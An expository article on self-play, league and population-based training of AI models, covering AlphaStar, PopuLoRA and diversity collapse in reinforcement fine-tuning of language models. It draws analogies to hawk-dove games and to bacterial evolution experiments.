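In self-play, a model's opponent, partner or problem-setter is itself, a past copy or another model in training. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) begins its history of self-play with TD-Gammon, a 1992 backgammon program that IBM researchers improved by having it play against versions of itself. DeepMind's AlphaZero later used self-play to reach superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi.

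Self-play makes rewards depend on frequency even with only one lineage. Suppose a single policy plays hawk with probability p against a copy of itself with the same weights. At p = 0.2, the opponent rarely fights, so hawk earns 1.4 on average and dove earns 0.8, and training raises p. At p = 0.8, hawk earns −0.4 and dove earns 0.2, so training lowers p. The policy settles at p = 0.5, the same frequency of hawk that the animal population reaches.

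The result depends on updating the opponent along with the learner. If the program froze the opponent at p = 0.2, hawk would always earn 0.6 more than dove. With the rewards fixed again, the policy would become a pure hawk.

The resemblance to biology is mathematical as well as verbal. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) matches concepts in game theory to concepts in reinforcement learning, with the replicator equation describing how a learning rule behaves as its step size approaches zero. It includes a 1997 theorem by Börgers and Sarin that establishes this for a simple learning rule. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) reviews later work on policy gradients, the family of methods that includes GRPO. In that work, Bernasconi and colleagues proved that evolutionarily stable strategies are stable under training in symmetric games.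 An evolutionarily stable strategy is one that no rare mutant can displace once everybody uses it, such as playing hawk half the time in the game above.

Two copies of one model can behave as rivals or as a team, depending on how the training program assigns credit. In the calculation above, each copy learns from its own payoff. If the program instead rewarded both copies with their combined payoff, training would raise the average payoff, 1 − 2p², and the policy would become a pure dove, earning 1 per meeting instead of 0.5. Animals have no designer to choose how credit is assigned, but relatedness can also push selection toward cooperation.

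Self-play can also produce positive frequency dependence. In a game where two players have to meet at one of several landmarks without talking, the best landmark is whichever one the partner usually picks. Once a policy starts to favour one landmark, training strengthens that preference. *PopGen* (2026) reports five experiments that tried to get variety in such a game by training four self-play policies separately from different random seeds. Only one experiment produced policies that together covered all four landmarks, and in another all four policies settled on the same one.

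Chance alone explains most of this. If four policies each picked one of four landmarks at random, they would cover all four only about 9% of the time. Nothing in separate training runs pushes one policy away from what another is already doing. Archived checkpoints didn't help either, because they followed the same conventions as the finished policies and differed only in skill. Lineages that never interact are independent samples, so there is no frequency-dependent selection between them.

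### Cycling and forgetting

Rock-paper-scissors shows what a single lineage still lacks when it plays itself. Score a win as +1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0, and suppose the policy currently plays rock 60% of the time and the other two moves 20% each. Against a copy of itself:

- rock earns 0.2 − 0.2 = 0, since it beats scissors and loses to paper
- paper earns 0.6 − 0.2 = +0.4
- scissors earns 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4

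Training makes paper more common. Once paper dominates, scissors becomes the best move, and once scissors dominates, rock does. With tiny steps under the replicator equation, the policy circles forever around the point where it plays each move a third of the time. With larger steps, the circles widen until the policy plays one move almost exclusively before shifting to the next.

The policy's average score against itself is zero at every point on the circle, so the score doesn't show that training has stopped making progress. The history of play can also look balanced, because the average of the policies over time can approach one-third of each move while the current policy remains easy to beat. The guarantees that *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* lists for this kind of learning in zero-sum games apply to this average.

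A biological population can cycle in the same way. In a large population, a few scissors-players survive while rock is common, with their abilities intact, and multiply when paper returns. A small population can lose them by chance, as the simulation lost its doves. A single network that has stopped playing scissors, however, keeps no separate copy of a scissors-player.

Playing scissors takes no skill, but a network that abandons a strategy in a complex game may lose months of simulated practice. DeepMind describes a vicious circle in which an agent neglects a sound strategy because another is easier to improve. Without practice, the neglected strategy performs worse, so it looks even less worth using. The agent may also forget how to beat an older version of itself.

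One remedy is fictitious self-play, in which the learner trains against all its past versions, not just the latest. Suppose the first version always plays rock and the second always plays paper. Ordinary self-play trains the third against paper alone, so it learns scissors. Fictitious self-play trains it against an even mixture of the two. Scissors then earns 0 on average, because it loses to rock and beats paper, while paper earns +0.5, because it beats rock and ties with paper. The third version therefore keeps playing paper. Scissors becomes the best reply only once the archive contains enough versions that play paper. The learner switches moves less and less often, and in two-player zero-sum games the mixture of past versions approaches a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own.

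The archive substitutes for the separate storage in a population. Old strategies survive as frozen copies, and because they remain opponents, they continue to affect which new strategies succeed. But the copies don't learn or have descendants.

### AlphaStar's league

The best-known attempt to deal with these problems at scale was AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that played the strategy game StarCraft II. Each player runs an economy, builds an army and fights with incomplete information about the opponent. The three races have different units, and many strategies beat one another in cycles. In 2019 AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level with all three races and ranked above 99.8% of human players. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes its training.

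Every agent began as a copy of a network that had learned to imitate human games. The researchers then trained twelve agents at the same time in what they called a league, with three kinds of role:

- Three main agents, one for each race, trained to beat everyone. These were the agents that later played against humans.
- Three main exploiters trained to beat the current main agents. A main exploiter could succeed with a trick that worked against nobody else, and the main agents then had to learn to defend against it.
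- Six league exploiters looked for weaknesses that all the players in the league had in common.

All twelve agents regularly added frozen copies of themselves to the league, which grew to almost 900 players. Each role had its own rules for choosing opponents and restarting. Vinyals and colleagues had the main agents play 35% of their games against current main agents, 50% against past players from the whole league, and 15% against past exploiters and old main agents that the current one could no longer beat. Main agents never restarted. A main exploiter added a copy of itself to the league when it beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or when its time ran out, and then restarted from the imitation network to look for a new weakness. League exploiters had a 25% chance of restarting each time they added a copy.

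For games against past players, the program favored opponents that were harder to beat. If the agent's chance of winning against an opponent was x, the opponent's weight was (1 − x) raised to some power. With a power of 2, three opponents that the agent beats 90%, 50% and 20% of the time get weights of 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, so they appear in about 1%, 28% and 71% of its games. An opponent that always loses is never chosen, but if the agent starts to forget how to beat it, x falls and the opponent is chosen again. This weighting avoids most of the games that fictitious self-play devotes to opponents the agent nearly always beats.

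The researchers compared four ways of choosing opponents in a smaller version of the experiment, with one map, one race and only main agents. They measured strength with Elo ratings, as in chess, and measured forgetting with the lowest win rate against any past version, averaged over training.

| Opponents | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Current agents only (plain self-play) | 1,519 | 46% |
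| All past players equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past players, weighted by difficulty | 1,273 | 70% |
| Half current agents, half weighted past players | 1,540 | 71% |

Plain self-play was almost as strong as the best mixture, which led it by 21 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 53% of games. But on average during training, some earlier version beat the plain self-play agent more often than not. Playing only past opponents stopped the agent from forgetting how to beat them, but slowed its improvement. The mixture improved as fast as plain self-play and avoided the forgetting.

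Adding exploiters had a larger effect on strength. The main agents' rating rose from 1,540 to 1,693 with main exploiters, and to 1,824 when league exploiters were added as well. The total gain of 284 points corresponds to winning about 84% of games against the version without exploiters. A separate measure of the whole league's performance against other leagues rose from 6% to 35% and then to 62%. In the full-scale run, the main exploiters became less successful over time, which suggests that the main agents had fewer easy weaknesses left. The strongest mixture of players at any time also consisted mostly of recent ones, as expected if the league was improving rather than cycling through the same strategies.

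These gains took a lot of computation. Each of the twelve agents used 32 of Google's specialized AI chips for 44 days. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes the extra computation that the three roles require and lists several later attempts to improve the league procedure.

The league also depended heavily on human games for its variety. In the smaller experiment, an agent trained without any human data reached an Elo rating of only 149. The rating of 1,540 required starting from the imitation network, penalizing drift from that network, and rewarding the agent for following openings sampled from human players. Competition preserved and improved strategies that people had already discovered, but there is little evidence that it could have produced them without human data.

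AlphaStar's league had frequency-dependent rewards and long-term memory, but very little natural selection. No main agent could replace another, frozen players left no descendants, and exploiters that restarted went back to the common ancestor whether they had succeeded or failed. The league was closer to a training camp with many sparring partners than to a breeding population, and that was enough to suppress cycling and forgetting.

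Developers still use designs of this kind. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a poker agent that plays against a league of strong players, a set of hand-made players with deliberate flaws, and past versions of itself.

### Teachers and students

For language models, self-play often means setting and solving problems. In Absolute Zero Reasoner, a method from 2025, one model writes short programming puzzles and then tries to solve them, so no human has to supply any. The solver might have to find an input that produces a given output, predict a program's output, or write a function that fits some examples. A Python program checks the answers. As in the hawk-dove game, the reward for a given kind of puzzle depends on the model's current behaviour, because the puzzle-setter earns a reward only while the solver sometimes fails.

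*PopuLoRA* (Creus Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues, 2026) found that self-play can collapse when one set of weights both creates and solves the puzzles. The solver's success rate climbed and levelled off near 100%, which left the model almost nothing to learn from. The puzzles also became simpler, and by step 100 they were as trivial as a function that multiplies a number by three.

Their alternative was a population of four teachers and four students. Each was a LoRA adapter, a small set of trainable weights added to a frozen base model, in this case a 7-billion-weight Qwen model for coding. One training step went as follows:

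1. The program paired each teacher with a student of similar strength, using ratings that it updated after every match and a selection method adapted from AlphaStar.
2. Each teacher wrote 72 puzzles, and the program discarded any that didn't run properly.
3. The student tried each remaining puzzle eight times. It earned +1 for a right answer, −0.5 for a wrong one and −1 for an answer in an unusable format.
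4. The teacher earned 1 minus the student's success rate, except that it earned 0 for a puzzle the student never solved and −1 for an invalid one.
5. Training updated all eight adapters.

A teacher earned 0.75 for a puzzle that the student solved twice in eight tries. It earned nothing for a puzzle that was impossible or that the student always solved, so the best puzzles were those the student could only just solve. Every ten steps, the program replaced the lowest-rated teacher and student with altered or combined copies of better ones.

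Over 200 steps, the teachers' puzzles became more complex by all four of the paper's measures (depth of nesting, number of possible paths through the program, lines of code and number of variables), while the single model's puzzles became simpler by all four. The students' success rates rose and fell instead of levelling off, as the teachers repeatedly made puzzles that were too hard and the students then caught up. These cycles resemble an evolutionary arms race between predator and prey. They differ from rock-paper-scissors because the puzzles grew harder from one cycle to the next.

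Two of the paper's comparisons are weaker than they look. The multiply-by-three function, chosen to illustrate the collapse, was the most trivial valid puzzle from its step, while the teacher's puzzle printed beside it was of middling complexity. The population also kept producing new kinds of puzzle after the single model had stopped, but its four teachers write four times as many puzzles per step, so they would produce more kinds even if each were no more inventive than the single model. The opposite trends in complexity don't depend on either comparison.

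The researchers then tested the models on problems from outside the training loop. By their headline figures, the population averaged 27.0% on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming contest problems, against 17.3% for the single model. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition maths problems, it averaged 69.8% against 59.4%, even though the adapters had trained only on code.

The detailed results in the same paper are less favourable to the population. The single model scores 65.5% on MATH-500, with a spread of 6.1 points, which cuts the population's lead from about ten points to about four, less than the spread. On LiveCodeBench the single model scores 16.5%, which makes the population's lead slightly larger. The single model also leads on GSM8K, a test of school-level maths, although the text of the paper describes the population as better on every benchmark. Across all ten tests, the population's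 teachers averaged 44.9% and its students 45.5%, against 42.3% for the single model, and even the weakest of the eight adapters scored 43.6%.

### How much of the gain needed a population

Creus Castanyer and colleagues gave each of the eight adapters as many updates as the single model, so the population had eight times as many in total (1,600 adapter-steps against 200). The running times were much closer, 80 hours against 61 on the same machine, because the adapters shared the computation of the frozen base model. Someone with one machine and limited time might reasonably ignore the difference in total training, but it seriously weakens the evidence that interaction between lineages caused the improvement. The extra training could have helped individual adapters, because each student learned from puzzles that other adapters had been trained to write, and a child that combined two parents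 inherited the results of both parents' training.

A fairer control would give the single model eight times as many puzzles per step, or train eight single models separately and pick the best. The paper includes neither, but it does include a published version of Absolute Zero Reasoner that was trained for 300 steps with all its weights updated. The best student equalled or beat that model on most of the tests, though this comparison doesn't match total computation either. Still, extra computation might not help a single model much once it has collapsed to puzzles it always solves.

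The experiment with one teacher and one student is more informative. These two adapters had separate weights, but neither had a rival for its role. The pair avoided the collapse, and its overall scores were as good as those of the full population:

| | Single model | One teacher / one student | Four teachers / four students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter-steps | 200 | 400 | 1,600 |
| LiveCodeBench | 16.5% | 16.6% / 17.3% | 27.1% / 27.4% |
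| MATH-500 | 65.5% | 72.2% / 73.8% | 69.8% / 70.0% |
| Average of ten tests | 42.3% | 44.9% / 45.4% | 44.9% / 45.5% |

Creus Castanyer and colleagues conclude that separating the two roles was "the primary driver" of the improvement. On that reading, the single model lacked an opponent with its own weights. Two lineages can provide such opponents for each other without ever competing for the same place, just as predator and prey species can drive each other's evolution without either replacing the other. Across nine of the ten tests combined, the pair scored about one point higher than the larger population.

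LiveCodeBench is the exception. The pair barely improved on the single model there, while the population gained about ten points. The greater variety of teachers might explain the difference, since a student that faces four of them can't specialize in the habits of one. The replacement of weak adapters or the fourfold increase in total training might also explain it. A run with eight teachers and eight students partly tests the effect of total training. After 100 steps, it had used the same 1,600 adapter-steps as the main population and scored about 21% on LiveCodeBench, which is better than the pair but well below the main population. Total training therefore can't be the whole explanation. The error bars reflect differences among adapters, not among repeated runs, so it is unknown how much these results would vary if the experiment were repeated.

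Separating the roles doesn't always prevent stagnation. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) examines a similar method that splits one model into a proposer, which writes reasoning problems, and a solver. Early in training, the proposer's problems stopped becoming usefully different, and standard measures of variety in wording failed to detect it. The paper suggests this happens because questions in ordinary language have no equivalent of a game's rules, which limit what an opponent can do and settle who has won. PopuLoRA's puzzles are closer to a game in this respect, because a Python program can run every one of them. PopuLoRA's experiments used one base model and one kind of checker, so it is unknown whether the arms race would continue in subjects where answers are harder to verify.

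## How diversity is kept or lost

Hawks and doves coexist because each type does better when it is rare. Ordinary reinforcement fine-tuning gives rare answers no advantage over equally good common ones, so a model that could solve a problem in several ways often ends up using only one or two. Researchers call this diversity collapse. Training a population of models doesn't automatically prevent it, because separately trained models can all converge on the same approaches.

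Variety within a model must be distinguished from variety between models. Five copies of a model that switches at random among five styles vary only within each copy, whereas five models that each keep to a different style vary only from one model to another. The same difference exists between a population in which each animal flips a coin to act as a hawk or a dove and one made up of some animals that are always hawks and others that are always doves.

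### Measuring variety

Entropy measures how unpredictable a model's choice is. It is the sum of −p log₂ p over all possible answers, where p is an answer's probability, and is measured in bits. A model that uses four methods equally often has an entropy of 2 bits. If it uses one method 85% of the time and the others 5% each, the entropy is 0.85 bits, and if it always uses the same method, the entropy is zero. Entropy depends only on the probabilities of the answers, not their content, so four rewordings of one proof count as much as four different proofs.

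Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose one model has a 30% chance of solving each of ten problems on any attempt, while another always solves four of them and never solves the other six. The second model is ahead on single attempts, 40% to 30%. With ten attempts per problem, the first reaches 97% and the second stays at 40%.

Entropy and pass@k mostly describe variety within a model. For variety between models, researchers often use a measure that *The Vendi Score* (2022) adapted from ecology. It starts with a table of the similarity between every pair of items, from 0 to 1. Dividing the table by the number of items, n, makes its eigenvalues (numbers that summarize how much the items overlap) add up to 1, and the score is the exponential of their entropy. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) describes the result as an effective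 number of distinct items, which runs from 1 if all are identical to n if they have nothing in common. Two items with a similarity of 0.5 score 1.75, and two with a similarity of 0.9 score 1.22. The researcher has to decide what counts as similar, and the score depends on that choice.

### Why a fixed reward narrows the answers

Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, trace the collapse to two causes. The first is that the objective does not reward diversity. If a checker gives every right answer a reward of 1, a model that always produces the same right answer and a model that spreads its output evenly over all the right answers both score 100%.

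The second cause is sampling. Take the earlier example of a model that gives a common right answer 60% of the time, a rare right answer 20% of the time and a wrong answer 20% of the time. One GRPO step on a typical group of ten goes like this:

1. The group contains six copies of the common answer, two of the rare one and two wrong answers.
2. The mean reward is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so each right answer gets an advantage of +0.5 and each wrong one −2.
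3. The common answer collects 6 × 0.5 = 3 units of credit in total, and the rare answer collects 2 × 0.5 = 1.
4. If each unit raises the model's preference for an answer by 0.1, the new shares are 69.5% for the common answer, 19.0% for the rare one and 11.5% for the wrong one.

The ratio of the common right answer to the rare one rose from 3 to about 3.7, even though every copy of the rare answer received the full score. The next group will therefore probably be more uneven, and the gap will widen faster.

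Eventually the rare answer stops appearing in the samples. An answer with a probability of 1% has about an 8% chance of appearing in a group of eight, and at 0.1% the chance is under 1%. Training can't reinforce an answer that isn't sampled, so its probability falls as others rise. Lochab and colleagues confirmed each stage in a toy model with three right answers, where they could see every probability. Even when all three started out equal, chance gave one a lead, and training increased that lead until the model collapsed onto that answer. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proved for a similar simplified setting that GRPO ends on a single answer with probability 1 if the steps are small and there is no penalty for drifting from the original model.

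*Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that a drift penalty doesn't remove the problem. In their model, training multiplies the probability of every right answer the program has found by the same factor, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose right answer A starts at 10%, right answer B at 1% and wrong answers at 89%, and the factor is 20. If the program has found both A and B, they rise to 65% and 6.5%. If it has found only A, then A rises to 69% and B falls to 0.3%. Eight samples have a 57% chance of including A and an 8% chance of including B, so B's probability usually falls.

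Gai and colleagues call this selection bias. They also describe a "reinforcement bias", in which likely answers gain more percentage points than unlikely ones. This second bias matters less, because when the program finds both answers, A gains far more points than B but stays ten times as likely, and their measure of diversity depends only on the proportions among right answers. In this model, the narrowing comes from the answers that the program misses.

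Researchers disagree about whether one answer's early lead tends to grow during training. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, calculate that GRPO leaves the ratio between the probabilities of two correct answers unchanged on average, so diversity is lost only through random sampling, much as in genetic drift. They expect STaR, which trains a model on its own correct solutions, to let an early lead grow. They expect DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, to even out the probabilities of the preferred answers.

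In *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) also attribute much of the loss of diversity to noise. They proved that an ideal update preserves the mix of right answers. For a simpler procedure, in which a model repeatedly trains on its own outputs and every output earns the same reward, they proved that sampling errors reduce entropy on average, but only by assuming that entropy is concave (curves downward) along every step the weights might take. In one experiment they gave every output a reward of −1. This punished frequent outputs most, which should spread out the model's choices. The theory still predicted that average entropy would fall, through rare but large drops, and the experiment showed such drops.

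The two accounts disagree largely because they use different equations. The drift account uses the replicator equation, whereas Lochab and colleagues use ordinary gradient steps, under which a rarer right answer loses probability relative to more common ones. *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026) also uses the replicator equation, but describes it as an idealized simplification of policy-gradient training. That description favors the self-reinforcing account, although neither calculation includes the effect of shared weights. In both accounts, nothing restores a right answer that has become less common than the others.

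### Narrowing that accuracy requires

Some loss of variety is harmless because it comes from the model making fewer mistakes. Huang and colleagues split a model's entropy into three parts: uncertainty about whether the answer will be right, the entropy among right answers multiplied by the accuracy, and the entropy among wrong answers multiplied by the error rate. Suppose right answers have an entropy of 2 bits and wrong ones 6 bits. At 50% accuracy the total is 1 + 1 + 3 = 5 bits. At 90% it is 0.47 + 1.8 + 0.6, or about 2.9 bits. Total entropy has fallen by more than 2 bits even though the mix of right answers hasn't changed. In their runs, wrong answers usually had several times the entropy of right ones, so a falling entropy curve is weak evidence of collapse by itself.

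In *When Reasoning Narrows the Move*, Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi (2026) separated the two effects in games small enough to solve completely. They trained an 8-billion-weight Qwen model on tic-tac-toe and three variants of it, using a solver to list the best moves in each position. The training was supervised, meaning the model imitated examples instead of learning from rewards.

Suppose a position has n legal moves, k of them optimal, and the model picks an optimal move with probability p. Its entropy is highest if it chooses evenly among the optimal moves and evenly among the rest, which gives

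h(p) + p log₂ k + (1 − p) log₂(n − k),

where h(p) is the entropy of the choice between a good move and a bad one. With six legal moves and two optimal ones, a player that moves at random has an entropy of 2.58 bits. A player that is right 90% of the time can have at most 1.57. If its actual entropy is 0.5, about 1.0 bit of the loss was the price of better play and about 1.1 bits was excess.

By this measure, much of the narrowing in the trained models was excess. Most of it happened in the first few passes through the data, before accuracy had risen much. Asking the model to reason before choosing a move lowered entropy in 21 of 24 comparisons. In the other three, the model was already almost perfectly predictable. Reasoning substantially improved accuracy only in ordinary tic-tac-toe.

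The standard training set explains part of this. It paired each position with one optimal move, the first on the solver's list, so a model that always played that move had learned exactly what the data contained. When Sha and colleagues listed every optimal move, using the same number of training examples, the models kept much more variety. With reasoning switched on, they were about as accurate on the training positions as models that had seen one move per position. The size of the excess loss is less certain because the researchers drew only eight moves per position. Eight draws from six equally likely moves would show about 2.0 bits of entropy on average, rather than the full 2.58. Part of the gap below the ceiling may therefore be a sampling effect, but that doesn't explain why one training set preserved more variety than the other.

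### What a trained model can still solve

Narrowing matters more if it stops a model from solving problems it could solve before. Gai and colleagues compared a GRPO-trained model with its base model, the version before reinforcement learning, at different numbers of attempts. The trained model was ahead by 9.5 points with one attempt and by 10.3 with 128. Its lead shrank to 0.7 points at 2,048 attempts, and at 8,192 the base model was ahead by 3.8. The trained model had apparently lost the ability to solve some problems that the base model solved very rarely.

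Results from very large numbers of attempts can be misleading, though. Answers in the AIME mathematics competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and 3,000 random guesses would include the correct one about 95% of the time. A base model with scattered answers could therefore improve its score on such a test without reasoning better. Few users would make thousands of attempts at a problem unless they could easily check the answers, as they can for computer programs and formal proofs.

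Other experiments found that reinforcement training widened the range of problems a model could solve. Hedayatian, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning*, fine-tuned two small models on maths problems. With 40 attempts divided among five separately trained versions, the share of problems solved rose from 69.4% to 71.3% for a Qwen model and from 70.4% to 79.3% for an IBM Granite model. The Granite model gained partly because it learned to finish its solutions properly. These results are compatible with those of Gai and colleagues, whose GRPO model was still 8.75 points ahead at 64 attempts. Forty attempts may be too few to reach the crossover.

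*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that the limit comes from the standard procedure and that reinforcement learning itself can go further. A model learns nothing from problems it never solves in training, including those just beyond its ability. The paper uses a curriculum to provide enough outside structure for rewards to become informative. PopuLoRA's teachers, which were rewarded most for puzzles their students could only just solve, served a similar purpose.

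### Bacteria in still and shaken flasks

Biologists have directly tested whether having a population is enough to keep variety. *Experimental evolution in biofilm populations* (Steenackers, Parijs and colleagues, 2016) reviews research that began with a 1998 experiment by Paul Rainey and Michael Travisano. They grew the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* in small glass vessels of nutrient broth. Each population descended from a single cell, so any variety had to come from new mutations. They kept some vessels still and shook the others constantly.

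In the still vessels, the bacteria diversified extensively within three days. Three main types, named for the look of their colonies, appeared repeatedly: smooth, wrinkly spreader and fuzzy spreader. Each did best in a different part of the vessel. Wrinkly spreaders, for example, stuck together in a mat on the surface, where they had both oxygen and food. In the shaken vessels, which had no distinct surface or depths to specialize in, the colonies all still looked alike.

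To test whether one type would eventually take over in the still vessels too, only more slowly, the researchers let ten still populations diversify for a week and used a sample of each to start two new ones, one still and one shaken. Over the next two weeks, the still populations remained diverse, while the shaken ones quickly lost their diversity. Diversity returned when the researchers moved bacteria from shaken vessels back to still ones.

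They also tested whether each type could invade when rare, by mixing it with another type at a ratio of about one to a hundred. The rare type became more common in five of the six pairings, but fuzzy spreaders failed to invade wrinkly spreaders. Rare types had an advantage partly because the wrinkly spreaders' mat grew too heavy as they became common and sank, taking them away from the oxygen.

Shaken and still vessels both held large populations with mutation, inheritance and competition, but only the still vessels had different niches for different types. In the shaken vessels, which had a single niche, selection removed variety, as it does when variant A replaces variant B.

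Bacteria can diversify without still conditions. *The Repeatability of Adaptive Radiation During Long-Term Experimental Evolution of Escherichia coli* reports that they repeatedly evolved into different specialists in well-mixed flasks when the broth contained two kinds of food. In *Compost spatial heterogeneity promotes evolutionary diversification of a bacterium*, van Houte, Padfield and colleagues (2020) found that *P. fluorescens* produced more specialists in undisturbed potting compost, while generalists dominated in compost mixed with water. Their competition experiments suggested that patchy resources caused this difference, rather than some other effect of adding water. *Co-Existence Slows Diversification in Experimental Populations of E. coli and P. fluorescens* cites earlier work in which natural microbial communities limited the diversification of *P. fluorescens* by leaving fewer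 niches open.

### Five adapters with nearly the same habits

Separately trained language models resemble the shaken vessels. Hedayatian and colleagues trained populations of five adapters on a shared frozen model, using PPO to teach each adapter to solve maths problems. PPO is an older relative of GRPO that uses a trained network instead of a group average to estimate how well an answer should score. The researchers described each adapter by four averages over its correct solutions: how much Python code it wrote, how often it checked its own work, how many mathematical symbols it typeset, and how much it used formatting such as lists.

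Five independently trained Qwen adapters had a Vendi score of 1.04 out of a possible 5. Their habits were almost the same, although a simple classifier could tell which adapter had written a solution 41% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. All five started from the same model and trained for the same reward, with no pressure to differ.

The researchers then added a repulsion term. In the formula behind their method, a population's value is the sum of its members' quality scores, minus a penalty for each pair of members. The penalty is √(f₁f₂) × exp(−d²/ℓ²), where f₁ and f₂ are the pair's quality scores, d is the distance between their styles, and ℓ sets the range of the repulsion. Two models with a quality of 0.4 and identical styles have a combined value of 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, the same as one of them alone. At a distance of ℓ their combined value is 0.65, and at 2ℓ it is almost the full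 0.8. A style therefore earns less reward when other good models already use it, which makes the reward frequency-dependent across models.

Under the exact formula, five identical models could raise the population's value by getting worse at maths, because they form ten pairs and the penalties for those pairs add up to twice the models' total quality. Hedayatian and colleagues saw this kind of instability in practice. Their final method keeps the reward for correct answers at full strength and caps the repulsion.

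| | Qwen, independent | Qwen, repulsion | Granite, independent | Granite, repulsion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendi score (maximum 5) | 1.04 | 1.85 | 1.03 | 2.57 |
| Accuracy, one attempt | 42.3% | 41.3% | 56.0% | 55.0% |
| Classifier identifies the adapter | 41% | 82% | 53% | 81% |
| Solved within 40 attempts | 71.3% | 71.5% | 79.3% | 79.1% |

Repulsion made the adapters much more distinct and lowered accuracy by about one point, but the last row shows that the more varied populations solved no more problems. The adapters differed mostly in how they presented their solutions. One Qwen adapter put 99% of its solutions into numbered lists. Another added Python code to 92% of them, usually after solving the problem in prose. It had no way to run the code, so it made up the output, and only about half of these outputs matched what the code would have printed. On a counting problem about seating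 boys and girls, all five Qwen adapters used the same method.

The adapters diversified in exactly the ways the four averages measured. The results were more useful when Hedayatian and colleagues chose measures closer to strategy. In the Atari game Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine, they measured how deep each agent stayed. Independently trained agents all patrolled near the sea floor. Repulsion drove some agents upward, and in four of five runs the best agent worked just below the surface and outscored every independently trained one.

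Repulsion keeps the adapters diverse, much as the surface and depths of the still vessels kept the bacteria diverse. But a wrinkly spreader gained oxygen by reaching the surface, whereas an adapter that took up numbered lists gained only the bonus its designers had attached to being different.

### Rewards for rare answers in a single model

If the reward is what keeps types apart, a population may not be necessary. The usual way to preserve variety inside one model is an entropy bonus, an extra reward for being unpredictable. It helps on some tasks and harms others. Gai and colleagues counted how many different correct solutions the problems in four tasks had on average, and measured how an entropy bonus changed success within eight attempts:

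| Task | Correct solutions per problem | Effect of entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 1.5 | −9.0% |
| Mathematics | 3.7 | −6.0% |
| Countdown with three numbers | 6.5 | +1.0% |
| Countdown | 15.7 | +3.4% |

The bonus encourages all variety, including varied mistakes. If a problem has only one or two right answers, most of the added variety is in wrong answers. The pattern across the four tasks fits this explanation, but four tasks can't establish a general law.

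Gai and colleagues propose differential smoothing, which adds −γ ln p to the reward for a right answer with probability p, where γ is a small constant, so rarer right answers get a larger bonus. For wrong answers, it adjusts the reward in the opposite direction, which penalizes rare mistakes more than common ones and discourages the model from spreading out its errors.

The extra reward for right answers creates negative frequency dependence inside one set of weights. Suppose a model always answers correctly, using one method 75% of the time and another 25%, and γ is 0.03, the value the researchers used for Countdown. The common method gets a bonus of 0.009 and the rare one 0.042, against an average of 0.017. Training therefore shifts the model toward the rare method until the two are equally common. The hawk-dove game has the same kind of stable balance. Plain GRPO would leave the model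 unchanged, because a group of all-correct answers produces no update.

Differential smoothing scored 12.7 points higher than the base model with one attempt and 1.6 points higher with 8,192, while GRPO scored lower than the base model with 8,192. Across several models and maths tests, differential smoothing beat GRPO by 0.2 to 2.9 points with one attempt and by 0.5 to 6.7 points with 64. Lochab and colleagues add a penalty for favoring some right answers over others. They report gains over GRPO of up to 10 points with 64 attempts on one competition, and similar accuracy with one attempt. Both groups used models with 8 billion weights or fewer.

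Huang and colleagues protected the original mix of right answers instead of evening it out. The standard drift penalty limits every change to a model's probabilities, including those that make it more accurate, while theirs limits only changes to the proportions among right answers. They trained a small Qwen model through 20 passes over a set of maths problems. Training without any penalty gave the highest accuracy on problems like those in training, but accuracy collapsed on much harder ones. The selective penalty gave better results across these tests than an ordinary penalty of similar strength.

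Rewards based on probability have the same flaw as entropy, because they are as high for a rare rewording as for a rare idea. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar therefore add a penalty for putting probability on similar solutions, and prove that in their model training then settles on a single stable mixture. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) gives a related proof that a small enough reward for dissimilarity spreads a model's probability over more of the right answers without reducing correctness. Both approaches need a measure of similarity between solutions, and a poor one would presumably lead to the same superficial variety as in the five adapters.

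Single-model methods lack the separate storage that a population provides. A model can earn a bonus for a rare answer only if it produces that answer, so if it uses an approach only once in a million attempts, even a large bonus will almost never reinforce it. Separate adapters avoid this problem, but they differed in layout and notation, and these differences don't show how much separate storage helps preserve strategies that are slow to learn. Hedayatian and colleagues also didn't compare their language-model population with a single model trained to favor rare answers, so their results don't show which uses the same computing power better.

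## Competition between lineages and population-based training

The five adapters were trained independently, so none could replace another. If one had gone wrong halfway through training, it would have kept using its share of the computation. In a breeding population, the descendants of a better lineage replace one that falls behind.

### Bacteria that block one another

The longest experimental record of competing lineages comes from a study of *E. coli* bacteria that the biologist Richard Lenski began in 1988. *What is adaptation by natural selection?* (Lenski, 2017) describes the routine. Every day, the researchers move 1% of each of twelve populations into fresh broth. The cells multiply a hundredfold, over about 6.7 generations, before they run out of glucose. The researchers occasionally freeze samples so they can revive bacteria from earlier stages. By 2017 the populations had passed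 66,000 generations.

These bacteria don't exchange genes, so each cell gets all its DNA from one parent. Successive generations therefore form a lineage in the same sense as successive versions of a model's weights. If two useful mutations arise in different cells, no cell can have both unless a descendant of one cell independently acquires the same mutation as the other cell. The two groups of descendants have to compete, which biologists call clonal interference.

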